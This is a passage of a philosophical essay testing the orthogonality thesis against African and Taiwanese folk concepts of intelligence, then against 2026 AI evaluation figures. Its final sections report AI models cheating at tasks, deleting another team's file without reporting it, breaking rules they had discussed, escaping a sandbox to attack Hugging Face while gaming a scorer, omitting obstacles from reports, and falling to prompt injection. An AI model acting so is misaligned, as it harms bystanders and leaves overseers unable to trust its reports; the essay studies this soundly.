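Häggström describes a picture Armstrong suggested to him that allows for such cases. All possible goals are spread over a landscape, and an agent's goal moves across it as the agent learns and reflects. A goal can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas every goal ends up at the same point if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There may instead be a limited number of resting places, like valleys where rain collects, with each goal's starting point determining where it ends up.

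In that case, people could still build machines with many different goals, but only the goals in the valleys would last. The buildability version would be false if it means that people can build machines that keep almost any goal as they become more intelligent. The possibility version would also be false if an agent must keep a goal for a long time to count as having it. The likelihood version would depend on how many of the valleys were good and on where engineers' methods started their machines. Häggström thinks the main task for designers would be to find out which valleys lead to good outcomes and to start a machine on the right slope.

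## What a folk concept can and cannot show about orthogonality

Where the valleys lie depends on how minds work, but the studies of the Chewa, the Luo and the Taiwanese are mostly about what people call intelligent. An argument from people's words to a conclusion about minds needs further premises. Those premises might concern what the words mean, what their users have noticed about other people, what the words are useful for, how children come to be both able and responsible, or which concept of intelligence researchers ought to use.

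### The argument from meaning

The shortest argument depends only on definitions:

1. A being has *nzelu* in full only if it is responsible.
2. A being with terrible final goals is not responsible.
3. *Nzelu* is the same thing as intelligence.
4. Therefore, a fully intelligent being cannot have terrible final goals.

The first premise is the reading that best fits the Chewa evidence. The second is doubtful, because a servant can be attentive, trustworthy and cooperative in a bad cause. But suppose Chewa speakers used *nzelu* so strictly that "a being of great *nzelu* with terrible goals" was a contradiction. The third premise would then be false of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. Bostrom could restate his thesis in Chewa terms by saying that more or less any level of *-chenjela*, or cleverness, could go with more or less any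 final goal. The definition of *nzelu* doesn't count against that, because a being that lacked *nzelu* could still be good at pursuing terrible goals.

The restatement isn't exact, because *-chenjela* is the knack of managing in difficult situations, as the hare does when someone is chasing it. A machine that made discoveries in physics and planned decades ahead would also need some of what Chewa speakers count as wisdom, such as an old dog's knowledge, gained from experience, of which holes have mice in them. Bostrom would have to include the practical part of wisdom and leave out whatever concerns the goals of life. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts like *nzelu* can be separated in this way.

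### Thick concepts

*Nzelu* appears to be a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel", "brave" and "selfish" do. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985. Philosophers contrast thick concepts with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate a thing without describing it much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that to call an act selfish is normally to call it bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent puts herself before others. Similarly, an adult who says that a girl has *nzelu* is both praising her and describing how she behaves.

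The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the description and the evaluation were separable. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can still agree that someone has made an overt sexual display, or they can say "lewd" in a tone that cancels the disapproval. Simon Blackburn agrees, and argues that we need to separate the two in order to criticize a concept. His example is the word "cute", applied to grown women. He thinks that people who use it this way are reacting to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or envy, and that we can't object to the reaction unless we can distinguish it from the appearance. A Chewa girl who thought that adults overvalued obedience might similarly want to say that she was as quick as her cousin and merely argued more.

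John McDowell argued against this separation by imagining an outsider who doesn't share the values behind a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the word "chaste" to explain his argument, which is roughly this:

1. If "chaste" combined a neutral description with an evaluation, and the description alone settled what the word applies to, then an outsider could learn to apply it to new cases without any grasp of the evaluation.
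2. No outsider could do this.
3. Therefore, "chaste" does not divide in this way.

Williams agreed with McDowell, and thought an anthropologist had at least to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the local values. Hare rejected the second premise because he thought an outsider could apply the concept to new cases by seeing how they resembled old ones.

Suppose a surveyor in Katete has no interest in children but wants to predict which ones the adults will say have *nzelu*. He records which children bring back what they were sent for and how long they take. After a month he predicts most of the adults' judgements correctly, as Hare would expect. Then a girl sent to buy salt finds a neighbour's small son wandering by the road, takes him home, and returns late without the salt. The surveyor counts this as a failure. If the adults say she showed more *nzelu* than she would have by bringing the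 salt, he could have predicted their judgement only by understanding what matters to them. This kind of case supports McDowell.

It doesn't prove that the parts are inseparable, however. In *From thick to thin* (2009), Elstein and Hurka defend analyses that keep the parts distinct and still explain why the outsider fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they analyze a courageous act as a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for goods that outweigh the harm, and any act with this property is good because of it. An outsider can't apply this analysis without judging which aims are worth the risk. The responsibility in *nzelu* might similarly be analyzed as doing what others depend on you to do unless something more important comes up. The surveyor went wrong because he didn't know what the adults considered more important.

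In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen raises another doubt about McDowell's side. Evaluative words often seem to apply to things that have nothing in common except their value. Many philosophers think this reveals something special about evaluation, but Väyrynen argues that more general factors can explain it. Ordinary words can be just as hard to define. For example, it is hard to say what all chairs have in common without mentioning that people sit on them.

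The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it is about whether cleverness can be separated from goals, not whether description can be separated from evaluation. *-Chenjela* and *-tumikila* are both partly descriptive, since a child with the first is resourceful and adults can send a child with the second on errands. Adults may praise either quality. Even if nobody can understand *nzelu* without understanding what the Chewa value, a child may still be resourceful without being dependable. The surveyor can judge how resourceful she is by how well she gets what she wants, which requires him to know her aims but not to share them.

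An opponent of the thesis could also use McDowell's argument to claim that a superintelligent machine would end up with human values. The machine ought to be able to predict how people will use words like "chaste" and *nzelu*, and the opponent could say that it must adopt the values behind those words to do so. But Williams's anthropologist only has to imagine those values, and a machine might do the same, like the zoologist who predicts a peahen's choice of mate. The opponent would have to show that imagining a value well enough makes the imaginer hold it, and McDowell doesn't try to show this in his argument.

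### "Clever, but not truly intelligent"

English speakers sometimes say that a successful swindler is clever but not truly intelligent. This seems to treat him as intelligent in one sense and not in another. In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts regularly work like this, and called them dual-character concepts. Such a concept has two standards for membership, a set of concrete features and a value that those features usually serve. A scientist, for example, runs experiments and analyses data, which are normally ways of pursuing knowledge.

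In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (2023), Phillips and Plunkett describe the main test. Participants read about George, who runs experiments for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements on a seven-point scale, first that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and second that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. They also read about Laura, a pharmacist who cares only about her pay, and about a striped zoo animal with a donkey's DNA. On average, they agreed slightly with both statements for terms like "scientist". For terms like "pharmacist", they agreed with the first and rejected the second, and for terms like "zebra", they did the reverse.

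*Nzelu* could plausibly be a dual-character concept. Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi write that for the Chewa, knowledge is worthless if it can't serve people's interests or needs. If quick understanding is normally a way of being useful to others, a swindler who understands quickly has the concrete features of *nzelu* but doesn't serve its value. A Chewa speaker might then say he has *nzelu* in a sense but not truly. This would fit Serpell's remark that the "full meaning" of the word includes both qualities.

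But Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts are a distinct kind. In the first of three new studies, they found many cases in which supposedly ordinary terms produced the same pattern of mild agreement with both statements. In the second, supposedly dual-character terms produced it in only some cases. In the third, the pattern changed with the surrounding conversation, even when the terms and descriptions stayed the same. They also found that the original averages had hidden differences between terms, and that most of the terms did not show the pattern individually. Their explanation is that people use words flexibly in different contexts.

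In *Dual Character Concept Terms*, Keiser argues instead that such a term simply has several related meanings, and that French and Spanish mark them differently. This could be a problem for using the test in Katete, because the test depends on phrases such as "a sense in which" and "truly". A Chewa translation might add a distinction that the English sentences don't make, or lose one that they do.

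All three accounts allow for the swindler, whether "intelligent" has one meaning with two standards, several meanings, or one flexible meaning. A person who calls him clever but not truly intelligent still grants that he is clever, and Bostrom needs that combination of cleverness without responsibility. The argument from meaning therefore fails against every version of the thesis. It does show that a translator should not use *nzelu* for "intelligence" when explaining the thesis to a Chewa audience, who might reasonably find the translated thesis absurd.

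### The argument from observation

A word can also be evidence of what its users have seen. On this argument, the Chewa put ability and responsibility together because they found them together:

1. Villagers observe one another closely, often for a lifetime.
2. They would not use one word for ability and responsibility unless the two usually went together.
3. Therefore, the two usually go together in people.
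4. What usually goes together in people probably goes together in other intelligent beings.
5. Therefore, highly intelligent machines will probably be responsible.

The second premise does not account for children's ages. A girl of ten can find a good drying place and remember why she went to look for one, while her four-year-old brother can do neither. In a village with children of all ages, the abler ones will therefore tend to be more responsible, even if ability and responsibility are unrelated among children of ten. The interviewers in Katete avoided this problem by choosing children of about the same age, but the people who shaped the language over the centuries did not limit their comparisons in this way. The halo effect could also have led people to link the two qualities. The few measurements of ability and conduct in people give the third premise little support.

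The fourth premise is weaker still. In a hot country, a village might have thick-walled houses that are cooler in summer and also belong to the oldest families. Thick-walled houses in the next village will also be cooler, because thick stone warms up slowly, but they may not belong to the oldest families there, since the first village's oldest families just happened to build in stone. Someone who knew only that both patterns held in the first village couldn't tell which would hold elsewhere. Likewise, we can't tell whether a link between ability and responsibility in people would extend to machines without knowing what causes it.

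The link between intelligence and responsibility might come from self-interest, since a clever child sees sooner than others that neighbours stop trusting someone who lets them down. This cause would also apply to a machine, but only while it needed people's cooperation, and it would leave the machine's final goals unchanged. Or the link might come from human nature, if the same inherited temperament makes people attentive both to problems and to one another. In that case, it would extend only to minds with a similar temperament.

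Bostrom warns against assuming that nonhuman minds would share human motives. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist evidently assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks an evolved alien would probably care about some familiar things, such as food, injury and perhaps its offspring. A social alien might also be loyal to its group and resent members who didn't do their share. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. The villagers' experience would therefore be a better guide to a social alien than to a machine designed from scratch.

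Some machines might be more like us than the alien is. Bostrom says that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after engineers made it superintelligent, though copying or improving it could also corrupt them. If ability and responsibility go together in people, they might well go together in such copies, at least at first. But villagers have seen only a small range of ability, and even a reliable pattern among their neighbours might not continue far beyond that range.

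The argument from observation gives weak evidence against the likelihood version, mainly for machines that resemble people. It doesn't count against the possibility version, because anyone who says that intelligence and responsibility *usually* go together accepts that there are exceptions. Each clever villain shows that intelligence can exist without responsibility, at least at a human level of ability.

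### What the word is useful for

Adults in Katete have a practical reason to join the two qualities in one word, whether or not the qualities tend to occur together. A girl will fail at the errand if she can't recognize a dry place or if she goes off to play. Suppose that 50 of a district's 100 children are able enough for the errand, 50 are dependable enough, and the two qualities are unrelated. Then 25 children have both. An adult who asked a neighbour only for an able child would get a dependable one half the time, so a word for children with both qualities would make it easier to ask for a suitable child.

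Suppose instead that the 50 able children are exactly the 50 dependable ones. Adults who asked for an able child would always get a dependable one, so they wouldn't need a word for the combination. A word that joins two qualities is therefore most useful when people often have one without the other. This undermines the second premise of the argument from observation, because the Chewa could have had good reason to form the concept of *nzelu* even if ability and responsibility were independent. English has similar words. A car is roadworthy only if its brakes, tyres and lights all work, but nobody concludes from this that good brakes lead to good lights.

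Serpell stresses how far a community's words depend on its customs. The Bemba, another Zambian people, have a word for a woman who attends a birth as midwife and keeps certain obligations and privileges as the child grows up. "Midwife" is a poor translation because it leaves out everything after the birth. The Bemba word joins skill at delivering babies with a long-term duty because custom gives both to the same woman. We can't infer from this that skilled midwives everywhere feel bound to the children they deliver. *Nzelu* may likewise join qualities that a household wants in the same child.

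Williams thought thick concepts were especially useful for giving advice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that some people are better than others at seeing that such a concept applies, so being told an act would be cowardly can be "a genuine discovery". He didn't think thin concepts worked this way. Few people would accept that abortion is wrong just because a qualified professor said so, if they couldn't follow the professor's argument. A neighbour who has watched the local children for years is a good adviser on *nzelu*. A newcomer who wants someone to carry money to the shop can rely on the neighbour's judgement, even though it doesn't show how ability and responsibility are related in general.

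This account explains the concept without giving any reason to reject the orthogonality thesis, but using the concept might still affect which machines people end up with. If customers accepted only systems that were both capable and dependable, developers would have a reason to discard the rest. Most of the remaining systems might then be dependable, which would count against the likelihood version of the thesis if dependable conduct were a good sign of good final goals. But dependable conduct is a weak sign of such goals in children, and customers would see only how a system behaved while they were deciding whether to trust it.

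### How children become able and responsible

The children whom adults trust also get more practice. A girl who does well on one errand will probably get the next, and may become both abler and more dependable as a result. This suggests a better argument for a link between the two qualities:

1. Children acquire much of their ability by doing work that others depend on.
2. The same work teaches them to be responsible.
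3. Therefore, ability and responsibility tend to go together in children who grow up this way.
4. Machines that acquired their abilities in a similar way would tend to become responsible too.

A Chewa proverb says that no axe gets sharp in a blacksmith's workshop. Kaphagawani and Chidammodzi explain that the axe is blunt there and becomes sharp by felling trees. They take the proverb to mean that people earn praise through experience. The first premise applies the same idea to children, and it is plausible in a place like Kokwet, where young children did many of the chores. The second premise is also plausible, because when a boy stops paying attention, the cows eat the maize and his family criticizes him for it.

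A common cause of this kind can produce a real but modest correlation. In the simplest model, the correlation between two effects is the product of their correlations with the cause. Suppose the amount of household work that children do correlates at 0.6 with ability and at 0.6 with responsibility, and nothing else connects the two. Ability and responsibility then correlate at 0.36, and the more able of two children is also the more responsible about 62 per cent of the time. If schools become the main source of ability, so that the correlation between ability and household work falls to 0.2, the correlation between ability and responsibility falls to 0.12. The more able child is then also the more responsible about 54 per cent of the time.

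Parents in Kokwet came to distinguish intelligence at home from intelligence at school, which fits this prediction. A pupil who learns long division from a teacher gains an ability without anyone depending on her for it. If the development argument is right, the old Kipsigis concept of *ng'om* may have reflected a real link between intelligence and responsibility that weakened once children could also gain abilities at school. But parents may have noticed the difference only because schools gave them a reason to compare.

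The fourth premise doesn't follow from the others. A boy who minds cattle already cares what his mother thinks of him, dislikes hunger, and expects to live among the same neighbours for years. Household work may teach him responsibility only because he has these motives. A machine without them might do the same work and learn only how to avoid correction. The argument gives designers a reason to investigate whether systems become more responsible by learning through work that matters to others, but it doesn't establish that they do.

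The argument about how minds usually develop bears only on the likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis. It would also challenge the buildability version if responsible work were the only way to become highly able and always produced good goals. But the pupils in Kokwet became able in another way, and a program can become superb at chess by playing against itself. The argument challenges the possibility version even less, because it doesn't rule out a mind that developed differently.

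### Which concept researchers should use

Perhaps researchers should not have adopted the narrow sense of "intelligence". Serpell argues that every psychological explanation involves a subject, an author who explains the subject's behaviour, and an audience. Authors choose their concepts partly to suit the audience. Researchers who study people in poorer countries usually write for an international community of scholars, most of whom don't share the subjects' assumptions. Serpell cites an estimate by the psychologist Harry Triandis that only about 20 per cent of all psychologists who had ever lived were outside the United States.

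*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* asked for Serpell's article, but several reviewers found too little in it about the brain. The *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* then turned it down because its reviewers thought some parts too abstract and others too specialized. The article eventually filled a whole issue of a research newsletter.

The narrow sense of intelligence also has a history. Intelligence testing began in Europe and the United States in the early twentieth century, when schools wanted to identify children who needed special teaching and institutions wanted to match adults to jobs. Zambia later used similar tests to choose pupils for scarce places in secondary schools. A test that leaves out responsibility suits a school, which wants to know who will learn from its lessons and has teachers to deal with bad behaviour. *Nzelu* suits a parent who has to send a child out alone. Each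 concept fits a particular purpose, so neither is a neutral starting point for judging the other. Serpell quotes a colleague's caricature of much cross-cultural research as "how well can they do our tricks?", a question that makes the researchers' own skills the standard.

Bostrom uses the narrow sense for a different reason. He wants to predict what powerful systems will do. He might compare himself to an astronomer, who can explain the sunrise without considering how people describe it. Serpell discusses this comparison and rejects it for the study of society, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued that words for social life make sense only within the practices they belong to. Each view seems right for a different question. The narrow sense is suitable for estimating how much harm a machine could do, because its ability to design a weapon doesn't depend on anyone's customs.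 A concept like *nzelu* may be more useful for judging whether people can depend on the machine in a hospital or a household, since that depends partly on what they expect of one another there.

Replacing the narrow sense of intelligence with the wide one would not refute the thesis, because it would only repeat the argument from meaning. Müller and Cannon's broader notion of general intelligence has the same limitation. They need evidence that a machine good at planning would also reflect on its goals and improve them, and including reflection in the definition doesn't provide it.

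Researchers also have a good reason to measure the two qualities separately, even if they later combine the scores. Suppose that one girl has a 90 per cent chance of finding a good drying place if she tries and a 50 per cent chance of trying, while another girl's chances are 50 and 90 per cent. Each has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding, so a single score for *nzelu* might be the same for both, and a researcher couldn't recover the separate scores from it. An adult who wanted to help the girls would need to know that the first has to become more dependable and the second has to learn what dry ground looks like.

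This is a reason to measure both qualities, whereas intelligence testing has mostly measured ability. Researchers who record only ability can't find out whether abler people, or abler machines, are more responsible, so they have no evidence about the likelihood version. They may come to assume that the qualities are unrelated simply because they have never looked for a relation. Testing only ability also hurt the pupils in Katete who took a failed exam to mean that they lacked *nzelu*.

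Williams feared that when people step back from their traditional concepts and ask whether these are good ways to judge one another, they may stop using them and lose the knowledge they had through them. One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people might instead keep such a concept and change how they use it. Parents in Kokwet did roughly that when they extended *ng'om* to schoolwork.

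### Whether separate words support the thesis

If a joint word is poor evidence against the thesis, separate words may also be poor evidence for it. English speakers can say "brilliant but wicked", which shows that they can conceive of someone with both qualities. But people can have separate concepts of things that always occur together. People had the concept of water for thousands of years before they had the concept of H₂O, even though pure water has always been H₂O. The words "intelligent" and "good" might similarly be separate even if every sufficiently intelligent mind were good.

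The lack of a distinction in a language also doesn't show that there is no difference. Serpell points out that the "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" does not. English speakers make both sounds but rarely notice, because English never uses the difference to tell words apart. Chewa does use it, so *pa* means "at" and *pha*, with the puff of air, means "kill".

How people use their words for intelligence is better evidence than the words themselves. If Luo villagers and Kipsigis mothers judged their children accurately, ability without much responsibility is common. This gives the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis only a little support, because the children had ordinary human ability and the adults were judging their conduct, not their final goals.

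A feeling that the answer is obvious is weak evidence. Many English-speaking readers find it obvious that a genius could be evil, while most of Yang's research group in Taiwan found the opposite view just as natural. Each group's language and schooling may have influenced its view.

The table sets out how each consideration bears on the three versions of the thesis.

| | Possibility version | Buildability version | Likelihood version |
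|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the word | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| Observation of people | Exceptions give slight support | No bearing | Weak evidence against, mainly for machines that resemble people |
| Usefulness of the word | No bearing | No bearing | None directly, though buyers who insist on both qualities could affect which machines survive |
| Children's development | No bearing | Evidence against only if responsible work were the sole route to high ability and always produced good goals | Some evidence against, for machines that learn as children do |
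| Choice of concept | No bearing | No bearing | None directly, but it affects whether anyone gathers the evidence |
| Separate words | Slight support where people apply them to real cases | No bearing | No bearing |

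## What the concepts predict about advanced AI, and how present systems compare

Companies now sell AI systems that write software, do scientific work and carry out long tasks without supervision. Anyone who thinks ability and good conduct go together can therefore look for the link in machines as well as in children. Defining intelligence to include good conduct does not predict how a machine will behave. Chewa speakers could refuse to credit a cheating machine with *nzelu* and still not know whether a more capable one would cheat.

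### Four predictions that could fail

*Nzelu* yields a prediction only if we read it as the claim that more capable systems are usually more dependable. Across many pairs of systems, the more capable one should then be the more dependable one well over half the time. The prediction fails if this happens only about half the time.

The Luo ratings suggest another pattern, in which ability and conduct are two separate factors. Applied to AI, this pattern gives two predictions, either of which could turn out to be false. A system's ability scores would be of little use for predicting its conduct, but a system that behaves well on one test of conduct would tend to behave well on others.

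Self-effacement, the least secure of the Taiwanese factors, predicts restraint. People who know that someone is always more able than they are should also know the limits of their own knowledge. By the same reasoning, a more able system would be readier to admit that it doesn't know something and to avoid interfering where it shouldn't. This stretches the original idea considerably, because the raters were thinking of modesty rather than caution.

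Bostrom's possibility version of the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about averages. The likelihood version is easier to test. If ability alone does not determine goals, systems of similar ability may behave very differently when developers train them differently. It would be evidence against the likelihood version if every system above some level of ability behaved well regardless of its training.

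The villagers and students in the studies were talking about people and made none of these predictions about machines. AI researchers, much like the adults in Katete, can observe behavior but have to infer final goals.

### Cheating at assigned tasks

The closest thing to an errand in AI research is a task that a system could either do properly or fake. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, a system had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.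 A Chewa adult would recognize this as a lack of *-tumikila*.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

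We can compare these figures with ability by using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The index combines results in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A Chinese news report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), gives the leading scores in November: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs.

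Across the ten possible pairs of these five models, the more capable model cheated less in four and more in five, and one pair tied. So among the best models, capability predicts cheating no better than chance. But five models are too few to rule out a modest link, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Gray Swan's figure for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

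The evidence seems to fit *nzelu* better when the models compared span a wider range of ability. The best open-weight model scored only 46 on the October index, and open-weight models cheated far more than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find such a link. Its researchers asked models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer network, within stated limits. An automated monitor then checked the record of each run for attempts to go outside those limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes cheated, and that cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that training techniques, including training meant to improve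 conduct, have a large effect on cheating. This is close to what the likelihood version predicts.

Some of the models discussed in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then did it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. Like Häggström's imagined Go machine, these models were capable enough to recognize a rule and still broke it, though a defender of internalism can deny that they understood that breaking it was wrong.

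Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning against cheating, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. These instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four models a warning increased cheating. Even the models that improved fell short of the Kipsigis mothers' standard, because a *ng'om* child doesn't need reminding.

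Greater ability also makes the same misconduct more serious. In another test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a highly capable Anthropic model, a similar challenge with internet access and without the security safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Suppose that one system attacks the wrong computer in 4 per cent of runs and succeeds a tenth of the time, while an abler one attacks in only 2 per cent but succeeds nine times in ten. The abler system misbehaves less often, but it breaks into the wrong computer in 1.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for the first. A village that learned to trust abler children with bigger errands therefore could not safely apply that lesson to machines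 unless their dependability rose fast enough to offset their greater ability to do harm.

### Admitting ignorance and refusing requests

Artificial Analysis also tests whether models hold back when they lack the knowledge to answer. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the company measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that can answer few questions correctly can therefore do well on this measure if it declines the rest.

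Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows three of these models with their ability and cheating scores.

| | Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Cheated at tasks | Guessed when it didn't know |
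|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 0.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | between 8.0% and 19.5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% | 50% |

The models' ability scores are within three points of one another, but one model guesses more than five times as often as another. The prediction about restraint fits these results poorly. Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed least, scored 50 on the October index, eight points below Claude Opus 5.5. The heavy guessers scored higher even though the index gives a 5 per cent weight to not guessing, which Taiwanese raters might call self-effacement.

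Four models from three companies are too few to establish that more capable systems are less modest. A wrong answer also doesn't always show a lack of restraint. A model may give one because it tends to answer even when its confidence is low, or because it has high confidence in something false. The second fault is a lack of self-knowledge, a trait that Taiwanese raters put under intrapersonal intelligence.

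Restraint also includes refusing to do harm. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests involving computer attacks, scams and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models that could use tools on an isolated computer. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6 per cent, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often, at 44.2 per cent.

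M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3 per cent of the requests. If each try had independently had the average 44.2 per cent chance of compliance, the figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵, or about 95 per cent. It was lower because the model refused some requests every time and complied with others repeatedly. The average rate therefore hides a fairly consistent pattern across requests, just as an overall rating of a child could hide that the child is reliable with cattle and hopeless with money.

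Models complied 26.9 per cent of the time when their first step was to use a tool, and 2.1 per cent of the time when they began by writing a reply. The refusal may explain the reply, since a model that is about to refuse doesn't need a tool and would be likely to start by writing. The difference therefore doesn't establish that stopping to think makes a system behave better. In 29.5 per cent of cases, a model refused only after it had acted.

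### One kind of good conduct or several

Among the leading models, ability and conduct look fairly separate, as the Luo pattern would suggest. But a model that behaves well on one test doesn't reliably behave well on others. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least but guesses most, while Gemini 4 Carbon cheats more but seldom guesses.

Another Gray Swan test measures whether models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads while working for someone else. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro usually refuses when a user openly asks for something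 harmful. It complied with 8.4 per cent of dangerous requests in Arena's test, the second-lowest rate.

Resisting such an attack takes ability as well as loyalty, since the system must notice which instructions don't come from the person it is working for. The tests thus differ in how much ability they require, which could be one reason their results disagree. Another is that developers work on one fault at a time. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model it replaced. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

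Users may also judge the models by different standards from the testers. The American commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra rather badly aligned, despite its low cheating rate. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he credits it with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also warns that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Adults in Katete might judge a girl similarly if she brought back exactly what they had named but missed what they obviously needed.

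There are too few models for a proper factor analysis of these results, but for now two dimensions don't look like enough. Luo adults may have been able to speak of *luoro* as one quality because the same upbringing teaches a child to respect, obey and share. Developers' separate efforts to reduce cheating, guessing and manipulation won't necessarily produce a single quality like that.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

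Ren and colleagues (2024) looked at a much larger set of tests in *Safetywashing*. They ran dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the models' results on tests that researchers had proposed as measures of safety.

Many of the correlations were high. More capable models did better at judging ethical scenarios and at answering questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could pass off ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety, which they called "safetywashing". On other tests, including one of whether a model behaves harmfully in text-based adventure games, scores rose much less with ability or not at all.

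Knowing what is right is different from doing it. A test that asks which of two actions is wrong can measure moral knowledge, and more capable models tend to do better on tests of knowledge. If someone counted only those tests, *nzelu* would appear to describe AI very well. The models in the study are now old, and a newer one might do better on every test, but the reason for keeping tests of moral knowledge separate from tests of conduct hasn't changed.

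Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an attempt to measure conduct more directly. Its Safety Index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. If refusals counted double, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only half of the harmless ones would score (2 × 100 + 50) / 3, or about 83. A model that refused 90 per cent of harmful requests and answered 95 per cent of harmless ones would score about 92. So a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

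Artificial Analysis plots these scores against intelligence scores. Even a steep upward slope would be hard to interpret, because the company tests commercial models through their makers' own services, which may include safety filters, and tests open-weight models without any separate filter. A commercial model's refusal may therefore come from a filter, and such a refusal is not evidence of whether intelligence has made the model more careful.

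### Why abler models might score better on conduct

The main difficulty is that developers train their models for both ability and conduct. A rich company can pay one team to make its model more capable and another to stop it from cheating. If richer companies do more of both, their models will be more capable and better behaved, even if neither quality affects the other.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to trick an automatic scorer. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its users had authorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI normally puts around it, and that the newer, more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI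 had every reason to train this fault out after its public embarrassment, so the result may not support *nzelu* as a regularity, even though the more capable model behaved better.

Ability might still have helped, because a model that understands a rule well may need less training to follow it, just as a quick child needs fewer explanations. That would link ability to good conduct only when somebody is trying to teach good conduct. The same ability would help a model learn bad conduct from a developer who wanted it.

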